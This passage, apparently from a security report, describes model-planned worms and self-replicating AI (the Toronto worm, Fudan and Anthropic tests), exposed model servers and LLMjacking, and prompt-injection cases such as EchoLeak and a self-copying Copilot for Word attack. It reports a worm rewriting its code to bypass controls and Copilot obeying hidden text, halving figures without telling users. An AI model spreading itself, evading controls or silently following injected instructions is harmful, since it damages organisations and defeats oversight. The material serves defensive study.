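A filter's position also limits what it can catch. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) notes that defences at the connection between an agent and its tools cannot see messages sent directly between agents. The paper favours controls that an attacker can't affect by rewording a prompt. At the example company, a filter on incoming mail would miss a prompt that the mail agent passed to the purchasing agent.

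The company could make false alarms less disruptive by restricting the mail agent when the filter flags an email, rather than blocking the email. The harness could let the agent summarise the message but withdraw permission to save documents, update the notes file or contact purchasing until an employee has checked it. Twenty false alarms a day would then delay some work without losing any mail. The agent's ordinary permissions would still limit an attack that the filter missed, because they don't depend on recognising the text.

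## Laboratory tests of malware that uses a model to choose its attacks

Prompt filters do not protect against malware that breaks into the machines themselves. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) describes a worm, built at the University of Toronto and partner institutions, that uses a language model to plan each break-in. On a closed network of 33 machines, it infected an average of 20 in a week. The network had no internal barriers or active defences, so how much isolation would have slowed the worm can only be inferred.

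### From copying to breaking in

Some earlier tests measured only whether an AI system could copy itself, without requiring it to take over somebody else's machine. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, found that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves. Some used models with only 14 billion parameters, which can run on a personal computer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had run similar tests on their own models and judged the risk minimal. In later experiments at Fudan University, Pan found that models given a little prompting would also break into remote computers and copy themselves there.

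*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports a longer chain of break-ins, in which the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6-27B copied itself across four virtual machines on three continents, exploiting a different vulnerability at each hop. Physical distance did not protect the machines, because an attacker needs only a network path to reach them.

### How the Toronto worm works

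The Toronto worm runs on an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The worm scans the network from each infected machine, examines a target, breaks in, tries to gain administrator rights and installs a copy of itself. The copy then looks for its own targets.

A model this small easily loses track of a long task, so the harness gives it one stage at a time, supplies notes on techniques that seem relevant, and makes it try a different approach after repeated failures. Copies of the worm share stolen passwords and reserve targets so that no two attack the same machine.

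The model made too many errors when it tried to install the worm unaided, so the researchers wrote tools for it that package and launch a copy. These tools did most of the copying, but the model still had to solve problems they couldn't handle, such as missing permissions.

The test network imitated a company's servers, workstations and connected devices, with various versions of Linux and Windows. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, either a known software flaw or a mistake such as a default password. The researchers ran the worm 15 times for seven days each, starting from one infected machine and without intervening. Because the worm could rewrite its own code, they also probed the machines directly to verify its logs.

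| Stage | Average per run | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the planted weakness | 31.3 weaknesses | 82% of attempts |
| Gain administrator rights | 23.1 machines | 44% of attempts |
| Install a running copy | 20.4 machines | 88% of machines taken over |

The chains of infection reached an average of 5.1 generations and a maximum of seven. Guan and colleagues also state that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, and TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeats this figure. But 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. Dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 weaknesses identified gives 73.8%.

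Faulty attack code caused two-thirds of the failed break-ins, often after the model had chosen a suitable technique. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested six larger, frontier AI systems on realistic networks and concluded that they, too, could not yet carry out whole attacks reliably. A worm can tolerate many failures because another copy can try the same machine later. But on a monitored network, every failed attempt would give defenders another chance to notice the worm.

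The worm spread to roughly three machines a day and took about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. Code-Red needed about 20 minutes to find its first victim. At the Toronto worm's speed, people would have time to respond, but faster hardware and more efficient models would shorten that time.

### Why captured GPU machines matter

Only five of the 33 machines counted as GPU machines. Copies of the worm on the other 28 had to send their model queries to other machines. If defenders shut down one captured GPU machine, these copies can switch to another.

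Each GPU machine the worm captures adds computing power at no cost to the attacker, so a model server is valuable to the attacker even if it holds no secrets. Commercial AI providers can't stop the worm by refusing requests or closing an account, because it doesn't use their services.

The main experiments didn't test this part of the design. The researchers had 30 GPUs in total, so every copy of the worm used a model running on that shared pool. In a separate test with GPUs attached to the target machines, the worm installed both its model and a working copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts. The claim that the worm sustains itself therefore combines results from two experiments. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the shared pool may have made the main runs faster than a real attack starting with a single GPU.

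In their scenario, the worm runs its first model on GPU machines it has already captured outside the target company. Blocking outgoing traffic from the company's ordinary machines might cut the worm off from that model until it captures a GPU machine inside. The experiments didn't test such a block.

The example company is also vulnerable because malware on the mail agent's machine could use the agent's gateway key to query the company's own model. Since each target takes hundreds of calls, a strict rate limit would slow the worm considerably. The gateway's logs would also contain requests unrelated to mail.

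### No internal barriers and no active defence

Guan and colleagues call their network a worst case for spread, because every machine could reach every other. It had no antivirus, active firewall or endpoint detection software, which watches a machine for signs of intrusion. The results therefore don't show whether the worm could find a few weak machines among many secure ones, or survive once defenders began to respond.

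The worm also didn't hide its activity. It connected back to its other copies on unusual ports, added its own login keys to machines and reused stolen passwords across the network. Monitoring software could look for all of these signs. The researchers deliberately didn't give the worm the ability to conceal them, but a real attacker could use the same model to find ways to do so.

The paper recommends microsegmentation, which limits each machine to the few others it needs to reach, and zero trust, which requires authentication and authorisation for every request. It also recommends faster patching and fewer software packages on each machine. The researchers didn't test any of these defences against the worm. All 15 runs used the same flat network, so they don't measure how many infections segmentation would prevent. The results reported from the Fudan and four-machine tests don't measure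 this either, and Matsuoka's calculation can't establish it because its inputs were illustrative.

The experiments tested the barrier around the laboratory. The software that ran the virtual machines blocked outgoing traffic by default, and a local store of packages stood in for the internet. The worm never got out, but several times it rewrote its own code after a failed attack, and in some cases this bypassed security controls on the machine it was running on. The researchers had therefore placed every containment measure outside the virtual machines. This supports putting an egress proxy where malware can't alter it, as coding agents' sandboxes do. It is weaker evidence that isolation would stop a determined attacker, because the prototype also had built-in limits on its spread.

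### What segmentation could change

In a flat network, a well-secured machine protects only itself, because the worm can go around it. In a segmented network, it can protect everything behind it. Suppose a worm on a staff laptop at the example company can reach the model server only through the file server and then the mail agent's machine. It has to infect three machines in succession. If each had the Toronto average of a 62% chance of infection, and the chances were independent, the worm would reach the end of the chain about 24% of the time:

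$$0.62^3 \approx 0.24$$

On a flat network the figure would be 62%. The real chances would depend on how vulnerable the company's machines are, since every machine in the Toronto test had a planted weakness. If the company removed every exploitable weakness from the mail agent's machine, the worm couldn't use this path.

Segmentation can't block the connections that staff and agents need. Laptops have to reach the file server, so an infected laptop can still exploit a flaw in the file server's software. The four-machine chain shows that a model can find a different way into each successive machine, as it would have to in a segmented network.

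### Credentials and patches

The worm used stolen passwords to move between machines. An attack that needed a password worked only if some copy of the worm had already found it, usually on another machine, and copies immediately shared the passwords they found. If no password or key opened more than one machine, each theft would help the worm much less. This is inferred from how the attacks worked, as the researchers didn't test a network with better credentials.

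Patching would stop only some of the worm's attacks. The worm exploited known software flaws at an average rate of 52% and general weaknesses, such as misconfigurations and default passwords, at 55%. A vendor's patch can fix the software flaws, but an administrator has to find and correct the other weaknesses. Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, gives reused passwords and badly configured databases as examples of these in an interview in The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop*. He adds that a rarely used laptop, which a human attacker would have ignored, becomes worth attacking as a way to reach other machines.

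The researchers also tested three sets of flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The harness gave the model published information about the flaws, and the worm gained administrator rights in 41 of 67 attempts. But two of the three targets had flaws that only increase the rights of someone already on the machine. Patching these might not stop the worm from spreading, because it can copy itself without administrator rights. The third target ran Marimo, a notebook program with a flaw that lets an attacker run code remotely, and the worm succeeded in 13 of 27 attempts on it.

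Guan and colleagues expect such worms to exploit new flaws within hours of disclosure. Their experiments show that the worm can use information about a new flaw once it has it. The experiments ran without a live internet connection, so they don't show how quickly a worm would find that information on its own.

Cleaning an infected machine may help only briefly, because surviving copies of the worm can attack it again. Patching the flaw they first used leaves any other weaknesses open. In this respect the worm spreads more like a self-replicating prompt than a conventional worm.

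### Worms on cheaper devices

Protecting GPU servers would help less if worms could run their models on ordinary devices. In October 2026, Anthropic published experiments testing this possibility. Kumari reports in *TVs, appliances could become launchpads for AI-driven attacks* that researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 cheap Android TV boxes with 4 gigabytes of memory each. In another test, a nine-billion-parameter model set up a working language model on eight of nine types of hardware.

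GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices on a simulated network in four of five trials, and seven in the fifth. However, WAM's *Anthropic warns AI models could soon self-replicate* (2026) notes that the tests in which GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process were simplified, with some security steps removed. Smaller models, with 30 billion parameters or fewer, could do many of the individual steps but struggled to complete the sequence. Anthropic projects that models of this size could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

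The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV or oven* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois found the results unsurprising but cautioned that nobody had independently verified them. The example company could still cheaply put its meeting-room televisions and cameras on a network that can't reach the laptops or the file server.

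### Doubts about the size of the threat

Several security specialists consider the alarm premature. Trevor Horwitz of the security company TrustNet told TechTarget that real networks are harder to spread through than a laboratory because they have old systems, security tools and inconsistent settings. Security tools are the stronger reason for doubt, since the Toronto network had none. Inconsistent settings could also help this worm, which can adapt to each machine. Horwitz expects attackers to use AI first for separate parts of an attack, such as phishing or choosing an exploit. Mike Wilkes of Aikido Security also advised against panic, though he presumes some attackers are already building similar tools.

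Chandrasekaran considers people who use AI to improve their attacks a bigger threat currently than AI systems that act on their own. Papernot likewise stresses that a person has to launch a worm like his. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which self-replication capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication.

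Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes of model files around a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. This objection applies to the largest models, but a 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and compression can reduce that further. The Toronto worm also needs to copy its model only to machines with GPUs. A transfer of tens of gigabytes from a laptop to a model server should still stand out at a company that brings in models only through an approved internal store.

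## What scans, surveys and server intrusions show about deployed systems

The Toronto worm had to capture machines with GPUs to run its model, but thousands of model servers on the public internet already accept requests from anyone. Published counts of exposed Ollama servers range from about 1,100 to 300,000, and much of the difference comes from how researchers counted. Attackers search for these servers continually, and one group appears to resell access to them. At least one attack has also spread by itself between AI servers, through clusters that ran the Ray framework without authentication.

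### How many Ollama servers accept requests from strangers

Several groups have counted the Ollama servers that no longer use the default setting blocking outside access. Cisco searched the index of Shodan, a search engine that scans the internet for connected devices. Censys, which runs its own scans, published another count in *Ollama Drama* (2025). The largest published scan is *Silent Brothers*, a joint project by SentinelLABS and Censys that The Hacker News (2026) reported on in January. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* used Shodan again in April 2026, and NewMaxx (2026) reports a later estimate by the security company Cyera.

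| Source | Period | Method | Exposed Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | September 2025 | Search of Shodan's index, centred on Ollama's default port | 1,139 |
| Censys | One day in September 2025 | Scan of all ports | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely decoys |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | Repeated scans, counting every host that appeared at least once | 175,108 |
| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | April 2026 | Search of Shodan's index | Over 25,000 |
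| Cyera, in NewMaxx | May 2026 | Estimate | About 300,000 |

Censys counted nine times as many servers as Cisco did in the same month. Gaps in Shodan's index probably account for most of the difference, because Cisco's search could find only servers that Shodan had already indexed and correctly identified as Ollama. The search also missed most servers on unusual ports. Those made up more than a quarter of the servers Censys found, which isn't enough to explain the difference alone.

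Censys also had to exclude honeypots, decoys that imitate vulnerable servers so that their owners can watch who connects. More than half of the servers it first found were in one Amazon network. Over 70% of those machines offered 49 or more different services, while no Ollama machine at the hosting company Hetzner offered more than 26. A genuine model server has little reason to run dozens of unrelated services. Censys removed every machine with more than 45 services, which halved the count. The rule is rough because it would miss a decoy that imitates only Ollama.

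The SentinelLABS figure is much higher mainly because it covers 293 days. The scans produced 7.23 million observations:

$$\frac{7{,}230{,}000}{293} \approx 24{,}700 \text{ per day}$$

If the scans recorded each server about once a day, roughly 24,700 were reachable on a typical day, close to the 21,100 Censys counted before removing likely honeypots (decoy servers). The total of 175,108 includes many servers that appeared only briefly. The scans found 36% of them just once, while a core of about 23,000 produced three-quarters of all observations. Some servers may also have been counted more than once over the nine months, because home internet providers often reassign addresses, and 56% of the hosts were on telecom networks that include such providers. SentinelLABS doesn't mention removing honeypots.

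These differences make growth hard to measure. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* compares its 25,000 servers with Cisco's 1,139 and argues that better indexing by Shodan can't explain a 22-fold rise. But Censys had found 21,100 in September 2025, also without removing decoys, and the rise from that count is about a fifth over seven months. The two Shodan searches also differed, since Cisco's example query specified the default port and the later one used Shodan's product label. Cyera's estimate can extend the trend only if it covers a similar period and treats decoys the same way.

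### What a stranger can do with an exposed server

Most of the servers in these counts would not immediately answer a stranger. Censys sent two harmless questions to each of the 10,600 servers in its count, and about 1,500 answered at least one. Cisco got responses from live models on 214 of the 1,139 in its count. Most of the others had no model installed, although a stranger could have uploaded one. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* found that 8% to 12% of a sample of 254 European servers had a model loaded in memory at each check.

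Besides getting free model output, a caller can create a model on the server with standing instructions they choose. If the example company's server were exposed, an attacker might be able to change the instructions behind the mail agent's model without sending the agent an email.

SentinelLABS found that 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, and it rates exposed servers with this ability as the most severe risk in its data. The scan can't establish how many of these servers are part of working agents, because Ollama's description of a model shows that the model can request tools, but not whether a harness is connected to carry out the requests.

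Internet scans also can't count the servers that operators have kept private, so they don't show what share of all model servers is exposed. Wiz, a cloud security company, can examine cloud accounts from the inside. It looked for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. At least 80% of cloud environments contained an MCP server, and 5% had at least one exposed to the internet (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so no more than about one in 16 environments with MCP servers had an exposed one. Organisations that let a security company examine their cloud accounts may be more careful than most.

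### Who looks for exposed servers

Researchers run honeypots (decoy servers) to find out who searches for model servers and why. From 22 February to 3 June 2026, Zenity Labs ran decoys that imitated Ollama, OpenClaw, LangServe (software for publishing language-model applications) and LiteLLM (a gateway that passes requests to many model providers). The decoys received about 60,000 requests that checked whether a server was working, mostly with a greeting such as "hi", and about 31,000 that asked for the list of available models. None of these requests exploited a software flaw.

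Two addresses probably sent nearly three-quarters of the 60,000 requests, so the total is a poor measure of how many people are looking for model servers. One address sent a greeting to each of eight models exactly 2,619 times. The other sent about 23,000 greetings to 31 models while trying 40 different keys.

GreyNoise's Ollama honeypots recorded a similar pattern, capturing 91,403 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Two addresses accounted for 80,469 of them, all within 11 days. These sessions tested more than 73 model endpoints with trivial questions, apparently to find misconfigured proxies that would give free use of commercial models. GreyNoise attributes this campaign to a professional attacker because attempts to exploit more than 200 known flaws had previously come from the same addresses.

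Another campaign in GreyNoise's data tried to make servers contact outside addresses, partly through Ollama's model download function. GreyNoise thinks security researchers or bug bounty hunters were probably behind it because it used a standard research method to confirm that each attempt had worked. A firewall that blocked outgoing traffic would have stopped those connections.

Intent is difficult to infer from such data. Cisco and Censys also sent simple questions to other people's servers, and a honeypot could easily record their requests as an attacker's reconnaissance. A scan can also count a honeypot as an exposed server. Zenity Labs found that other security services had already flagged nine of its ten busiest visitors as suspicious or malicious. This supports its view that much of the traffic was hostile, but the purpose of the rest remains unclear.

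### The resale of stolen model access

*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a group that finds exposed model servers, tests them and sells access to models. Pillar Security, where Cohen and Fogel work, ran honeypots for 40 days and recorded 35,000 sessions from several groups. This kind of theft is called LLMjacking, after cryptojacking, in which attackers use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

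According to Cohen and Fogel, the group gets addresses from automated scanners and public search engines such as Shodan. Typically two to eight hours after a public scan, the group's own machines try common placeholder keys, list the available models and assess the quality of their answers. The group's marketplace advertises access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40% to 60%, while the owners of the hijacked servers or accounts pay the bills.

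One address that Cohen and Fogel tie to the testing stage is also one of the two busy addresses in GreyNoise's data, where it accounts for 30,514 sessions. The two companies were therefore partly watching the same operation, so their totals can't be added together. The overlap also suggests that someone sent the trivial questions GreyNoise recorded to check that the servers worked before selling access to them.

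Cohen and Fogel don't report that the operation spread from one captured server to the next. The servers lacked authentication, and Cohen and Fogel expect that requiring it would stop opportunistic groups like this one. Putting the servers on a private network would also have kept them out of Shodan's index. By late January, 60% of the traffic to their honeypots came from a separate campaign that looked for exposed MCP servers. Cohen and Fogel found no confirmed link between this campaign and the first operation, but they consider it more dangerous to a company's internal network because an MCP server may give access to files, databases or a shell.

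Attackers resell access to hijacked models, and Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that some also run their own hacking agents on exposed servers and direct them at other organisations. The Toronto worm could also get the computing power it needs from an open model server without breaking in.

### What published OpenClaw settings reveal

Scans show whether strangers can reach a system, but not which controls operate once they do. To study those controls, *AgentWorm* collected every OpenClaw configuration file publicly indexed on GitHub on 27 April 2026. The 104 files came from 88 projects and included 49 templates, 36 backups of settings people had used, and 14 files from active deployments. Removing duplicates and unreadable files left 82.

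| Type of file | Files | Require authentication at the gateway | Restrict shell commands | Use the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups | 36 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Active deployments | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Templates for Docker containers | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| All readable files | 82 | 51 | 3 | 0 |

Most of the backups required authentication at the gateway, the service through which people and programs connect to an OpenClaw agent. Authentication keeps strangers from calling the agent directly, but it doesn't stop a malicious message that arrives through a chat channel the owner has connected. None of the backups enabled the sandbox, the only built-in control that stopped the worm in *AgentWorm*'s tests.

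According to Zenity Labs, OpenClaw requires authentication by default, so a deployment may have it even if the operator's file never mentions it. The figure of two out of 14 active deployments could therefore understate how many were protected by authentication. The files are better evidence about the sandbox, which stays off unless the operator turns it on, but they would not show whether an operator ran all of OpenClaw inside a virtual machine.

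The sample also covers only people who publish their settings, who may be hobbyists or less cautious than companies that keep theirs private. None of the 36 backups restricted shell commands or used the sandbox. *AgentWorm* calculates that the true share restricting shell commands could be as high as 9.7%, and the same arithmetic would apply to the sandbox. But that calculation assumes the 36 files are a random sample, and they aren't. The survey is good evidence that people who share OpenClaw settings rarely use the sandbox, but it can't establish the rate among the roughly 40,000 active agents, and it doesn't cover other agent software.

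People also copy each other's written rules for agents. The researchers downloaded 393 community templates for the file that sets an agent's personality. More than half contained no security instructions. The rest typically told the agent to protect private data, for instance by never logging API keys, or to refuse certain topics. *AgentWorm* reports in one place that none of the templates told the agent to protect its own configuration files, and in another that fewer than five did. Either figure would leave nearly all users of these templates without a written rule against the change the worm needs to make.

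Complaints on GitHub suggest why some operators leave controls off. One operator spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approval requests, then chose a weaker setting. Another found that permanently approving one harmless command also approved the shell that ran it. *AgentWorm* recommends turning the sandbox on by default, which would protect people who copy a template without reading the documentation.

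### ShadowRay and its self-spreading successor

The clearest case of a worm on AI servers involved the Ray framework, which runs code for anyone who can connect to a cluster. De Yeager's *ShadowRay 2.0* describes this as a critical lack of authentication that remains unpatched because of a long-standing design decision. Ray's developers and the security researchers disagree about whether it is a flaw. Ray is meant to work this way on a private network, but any stranger can run code on a cluster that is exposed to the internet.

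Attackers first used this opening between September 2023 and March 2024, in a campaign that researchers named ShadowRay. In November 2025, *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reported a second campaign that had turned Ray clusters into a self-replicating botnet, a network of machines controlled by an attacker. According to FastNetMon's *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025), the malware submitted jobs through exposed dashboards, the web pages for managing a cluster, and then used Ray's scheduling functions to reach the cluster's other machines.

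Wiz adds that captured clusters searched for new Ray servers and attacked them in turn, which made this a worm. The attackers mined cryptocurrency and limited their use of the processors to about 60% so that owners were less likely to notice. They also took database passwords, cloud credentials, source code and AI models, and used some clusters to flood other sites with traffic.

The malware came in through the server software, so neither prompt filters nor a more resistant model would have affected it. Either authentication or network isolation would have blocked its entry from the internet, but both were missing. Neither would have protected the rest of a cluster once the malware was running on one machine, because a Ray cluster is a single trust zone.

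Rules that blocked outgoing connections to the internet would have limited the spread from a captured cluster, because the cluster couldn't have searched for new victims there. An allowlist with a broad entry for GitHub would have been less useful against the malware's downloads, because the attackers moved their files to GitHub after GitLab, another code-hosting site, removed them in early November.

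eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* quotes the researchers' estimate that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand when they discovered the first campaign. This counts servers that outsiders could reach, not infected ones. It may also include decoys and short-lived addresses, as the Ollama counts do.

### ShadowMQ and copied code

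ShadowMQ was a programming mistake that spread. Oligo Security found it in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's software for running its language models. One part of the software used the ZeroMQ library to pass messages between processes and unpacked them with Python's pickle format, so anyone able to send it a message could run code on the server.

Oligo Security then found the same pattern in other projects, whose programmers had sometimes copied the code line for line. The affected software listed in eSecurity Planet's *ShadowMQ* includes vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve and Modular Max, all of which run models for other programs. Even specialists rated the severity of Meta's original flaw very differently, and The Hacker News (2025) gives scores of both 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10.

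The researchers reported vulnerabilities, not an attack that moved from server to server. But a worm could use such a flaw because it lets the attacker run code, which the exposed vLLM socket in OSV's entry does not. Because the projects shared copied code, an attack on one package might need only small changes to work on another. A fix in Meta's code could not repair the copies, so each project had to find and replace its own.

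The affected code lacked authentication and a safe message format. A firewall that admitted only the other machines running the same model would have blocked outsiders, but an infected machine in that group could still have attacked the rest. Requiring a key at the main API port would not have protected vulnerable connections on a separate port that didn't check keys.

### How soon attackers use a new flaw

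Operators may have little time to patch. Attackers targeted LMDeploy, another package for serving models, within about 13 hours of an advisory about a flaw in it. Zenity's honeypots recorded attacks on a critical LiteLLM flaw within five days of its disclosure. A company that installs updates weekly could have been vulnerable to both.

An installed patch was the control LMDeploy operators most likely lacked, since few would have tested and applied one in 13 hours. A private subnet would have kept internet attackers from reaching the server during that time, whatever the flaw. Authentication would have helped only if the server checked the caller's key before running the faulty code. The speed of exploitation doesn't by itself make this attack a worm.

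Attackers can learn of a flaw from its fix before a public advisory appears. On 5 May 2026, Cyera disclosed a flaw in Ollama that let anyone who could reach a server read parts of its memory, including keys and other users' conversations. NewMaxx notes that Ollama had released the fix on 25 February without labelling it as a security update. For ten weeks, attackers could have found the flaw by comparing the versions before and after the fix, while many operators did not know they needed to upgrade. The flaw only exposes data, but stolen keys might give access to other systems.

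Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports that attackers often start work as soon as a fix appears in open-source code. Its honeypots also recorded complete intrusions. Some attackers sent exposed agents prompts that apparently told them to run a command and contact an outside domain, so that the attacker would know the command had worked. Wiz did not capture the prompts and inferred their likely form from what the machines did next. Successful sessions ended with the attacker installing cryptocurrency-mining software. Authentication would have kept these attackers from sending prompts to the agents.

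Other attacks exploited LiteLLM itself. Companies often use it as the gateway that checks callers' keys, but in one part of the program, a key that failed the check gave the caller unrestricted access. In another, a function for testing MCP servers ran any command the caller supplied. Attackers used this function to install mining software, and Wiz says other researchers have linked a ransomware group to attacks that combined this flaw with another. Wiz doesn't describe any of the attacks on LiteLLM as self-spreading.

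These operators had authentication, but programming errors made it fail. Network isolation would still have kept out attackers on the internet. The attackers also read LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory, so removing keys from files would not have protected the master key. A gateway like this may hold keys for every model provider a company uses, which makes it more valuable than most of the servers behind it.

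The example company can keep its gateway on the private subnet with the model server, so that only its own machines can reach it. An infected company laptop could still attack the gateway if the firewall let it connect. The company could limit the damage by giving the gateway only the credentials for the one model the mail agent uses, and by blocking its outgoing traffic to everything else.

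## Prompt-based attacks reported in deployed products

The attackers who broke into Ray clusters stole passwords and mined cryptocurrency at the owners' expense. The best-documented prompt-based attacks are weaker evidence of danger, because researchers carried out most of them, reported them to the product's maker and published the details later. But they do show which defences failed in products that companies already use. The most worm-like of these attacks spread through Microsoft's Copilot for Word, and two attempted fixes failed to stop it.

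### Demonstrations, attacks in use and confirmed harm

Reports of prompt injection often use similar words for very different events. The evidence comes in three grades:

- **Demonstration:** a researcher makes an attack work on a live product, normally with test accounts and test data.
- **Attack in use:** someone finds malicious text that an attacker has aimed at real users. An agent may or may not have obeyed it.
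- **Confirmed harm:** the victim, the vendor or an investigator establishes that an attack took data, moved money or changed a system.

A CVE number, which identifies an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, doesn't determine the grade, because flaws that only researchers have exploited can also receive one. Surveys don't always separate the grades either. Brodt and colleagues, for example, count published studies and real incidents together.

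Successful attacks are also more likely to be published. Researchers rarely write about failed attempts to break a product, and vendors seldom publish the attacks their filters stopped. Some successful attacks go unreported too, because a company that loses data through an injection may not notice or may not tell anyone. The published cases therefore can't be used to calculate a success rate, and they are more useful for learning where a defence failed.

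### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions with material it retrieves from their mailbox, files and Teams chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed in a demonstration that a single email from a stranger could make Copilot send some of that material to an attacker. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and it later received the identifier CVE-2025-32711.

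The malicious email stayed in the mailbox until an employee asked Copilot about a subject it seemed to cover. Copilot then retrieved the email together with internal documents, and the model followed its instructions. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, names four defences that the attack passed:

1. **Injection classifier:** Microsoft's filter should stop malicious instructions before they reach the model. The email read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI assistant, so the filter did not flag it.
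2. **Link redaction:** Copilot removes links to outside sites from its answers. The software recognised the usual way of writing a link but missed a less common one.
3. **Content security policy:** this is a list of the sites from which a web page may load images and other content. The attacker's site was not on it, but a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch outside addresses was.
4. **Source references:** Copilot normally names the material behind an answer. The email got the model to leave it out, so the employee had no sign that a stranger's message was involved.

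Aim's researchers could work on bypassing one defence at a time. Their odds were therefore better than the one in 10,000 that an attack would have against four defences that each independently stopped 90% of attacks. Their first version needed the employee to click a link. A later version used an image, which a browser loads automatically, but the employee had to accept an invitation to a SharePoint site. Using the Teams service removed that requirement.

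The attack is called zero-click, although somebody still has to use Copilot. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) assumes an employee who at least occasionally asks Copilot to summarise mail or find information about a project. Most people with a Copilot licence would do so in a normal week.

Ravia compares the email to a program with few rights that uses the rights of a more privileged one, which is the confused deputy problem. Ravia also says that, as far as Aim knew, no setting available to administrators could have prevented the attack.

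### How Microsoft fixed EchoLeak

Microsoft began fixing the flaw in the spring and completed the fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Aim and Microsoft made the flaw public on 11 June. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips the less common links and embedded images from incoming outside content, which closes the route that Aim used. They add that Microsoft reportedly introduced options that keep Copilot from using outside communications in certain contexts. These options would also limit other email attacks, whatever their wording, but Copilot may then miss a supplier's message that the employee needs.

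Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had dealt with EchoLeak before it affected any customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration in a production AI system", but they are referring to exfiltration in Aim's tests, and their own timeline records no exploitation by attackers. Microsoft's assurance depends on what its logs could show, because the attack hid its source from the employee, who would have had little reason to report anything.

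Reddy and Gujral recommend several further defences, including wrapping outside text in tags and instructing the model never to obey anything between them. Nasr and colleagues later defeated Spotlighting, a similar method, so tags alone would probably not stop an attacker as persistent as Aim's team. Reddy and Gujral's proposal to control access based on where content came from is more promising. Like FIDES, it would leave the access decision to ordinary software.

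The image route that Aim used was already known. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* traces it to a flaw in Microsoft's Bing Chat, which the blog's author reported in 2023. Microsoft was the first vendor to acknowledge and address the problem, and the makers of Claude, Gemini, GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT later fixed it in their own products. EchoLeak reopened the same kind of channel in another Microsoft product in 2025. The blog's newer work on Microsoft Copilot also concerns a vulnerability that a researcher demonstrated, CVE-2026-24299.

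In August 2026, Microsoft patched a flaw in both the personal and business versions of Copilot. In another demonstration, researchers at the security company Varonis had shown that a specially written web address could make Copilot run an attacker's prompt without the user's consent and expose sensitive data, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an AI-generated summary. The malicious text arrived in a link, so a filter that scanned only emails and documents would not have inspected it.

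### The Copilot for Word worm

EchoLeak took data from one employee at a time and did not copy itself, but a later attack on Copilot for Word did. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026) showed that instructions hidden in one document could pass into documents that Copilot drafted from it, and from those into others. This attack was also a demonstration, which Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, ran on Microsoft's live product.

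Copilot for Word can base a draft on up to 20 files, emails or meetings. The user can attach these sources, or Copilot can search the user's OneDrive for relevant ones. In Måløy's test, Copilot searched for material for a quarterly report and selected a malicious market analysis from a different folder than the other sources. The analysis contained instructions in small white text on a white page. Word removes colour and font size before it sends a document's text to the model, so the model received the instructions as ordinary text.

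Copilot then halved every financial figure in the report and copied the full instructions into it, again in small white text. It did not tell the user about either change. Måløy then removed the original document and attached only the infected report to a draft for the following quarter. Copilot again halved the figures and copied the instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026). An alert accountant would notice halved figures, but an attacker could alter only one number, or wait to alter any until the instructions had reached many files.

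After the first copy, the carrier is an ordinary document that an employee produced inside the company. Its author and location look normal, and scans of incoming mail don't cover it. Måløy argues that this change of carrier makes the manipulation harder to trace. Investigators would have to work backwards through every source of every infected draft to find the market analysis.

Måløy acknowledges Morris II as an earlier AI worm. He describes his own worm as one of the first publicly demonstrated to spread through documents in a mainstream office suite. Willison (2026) had often seen hidden white text, including in job applications, but none that deliberately copied itself.

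### Two attempted fixes in 144 days

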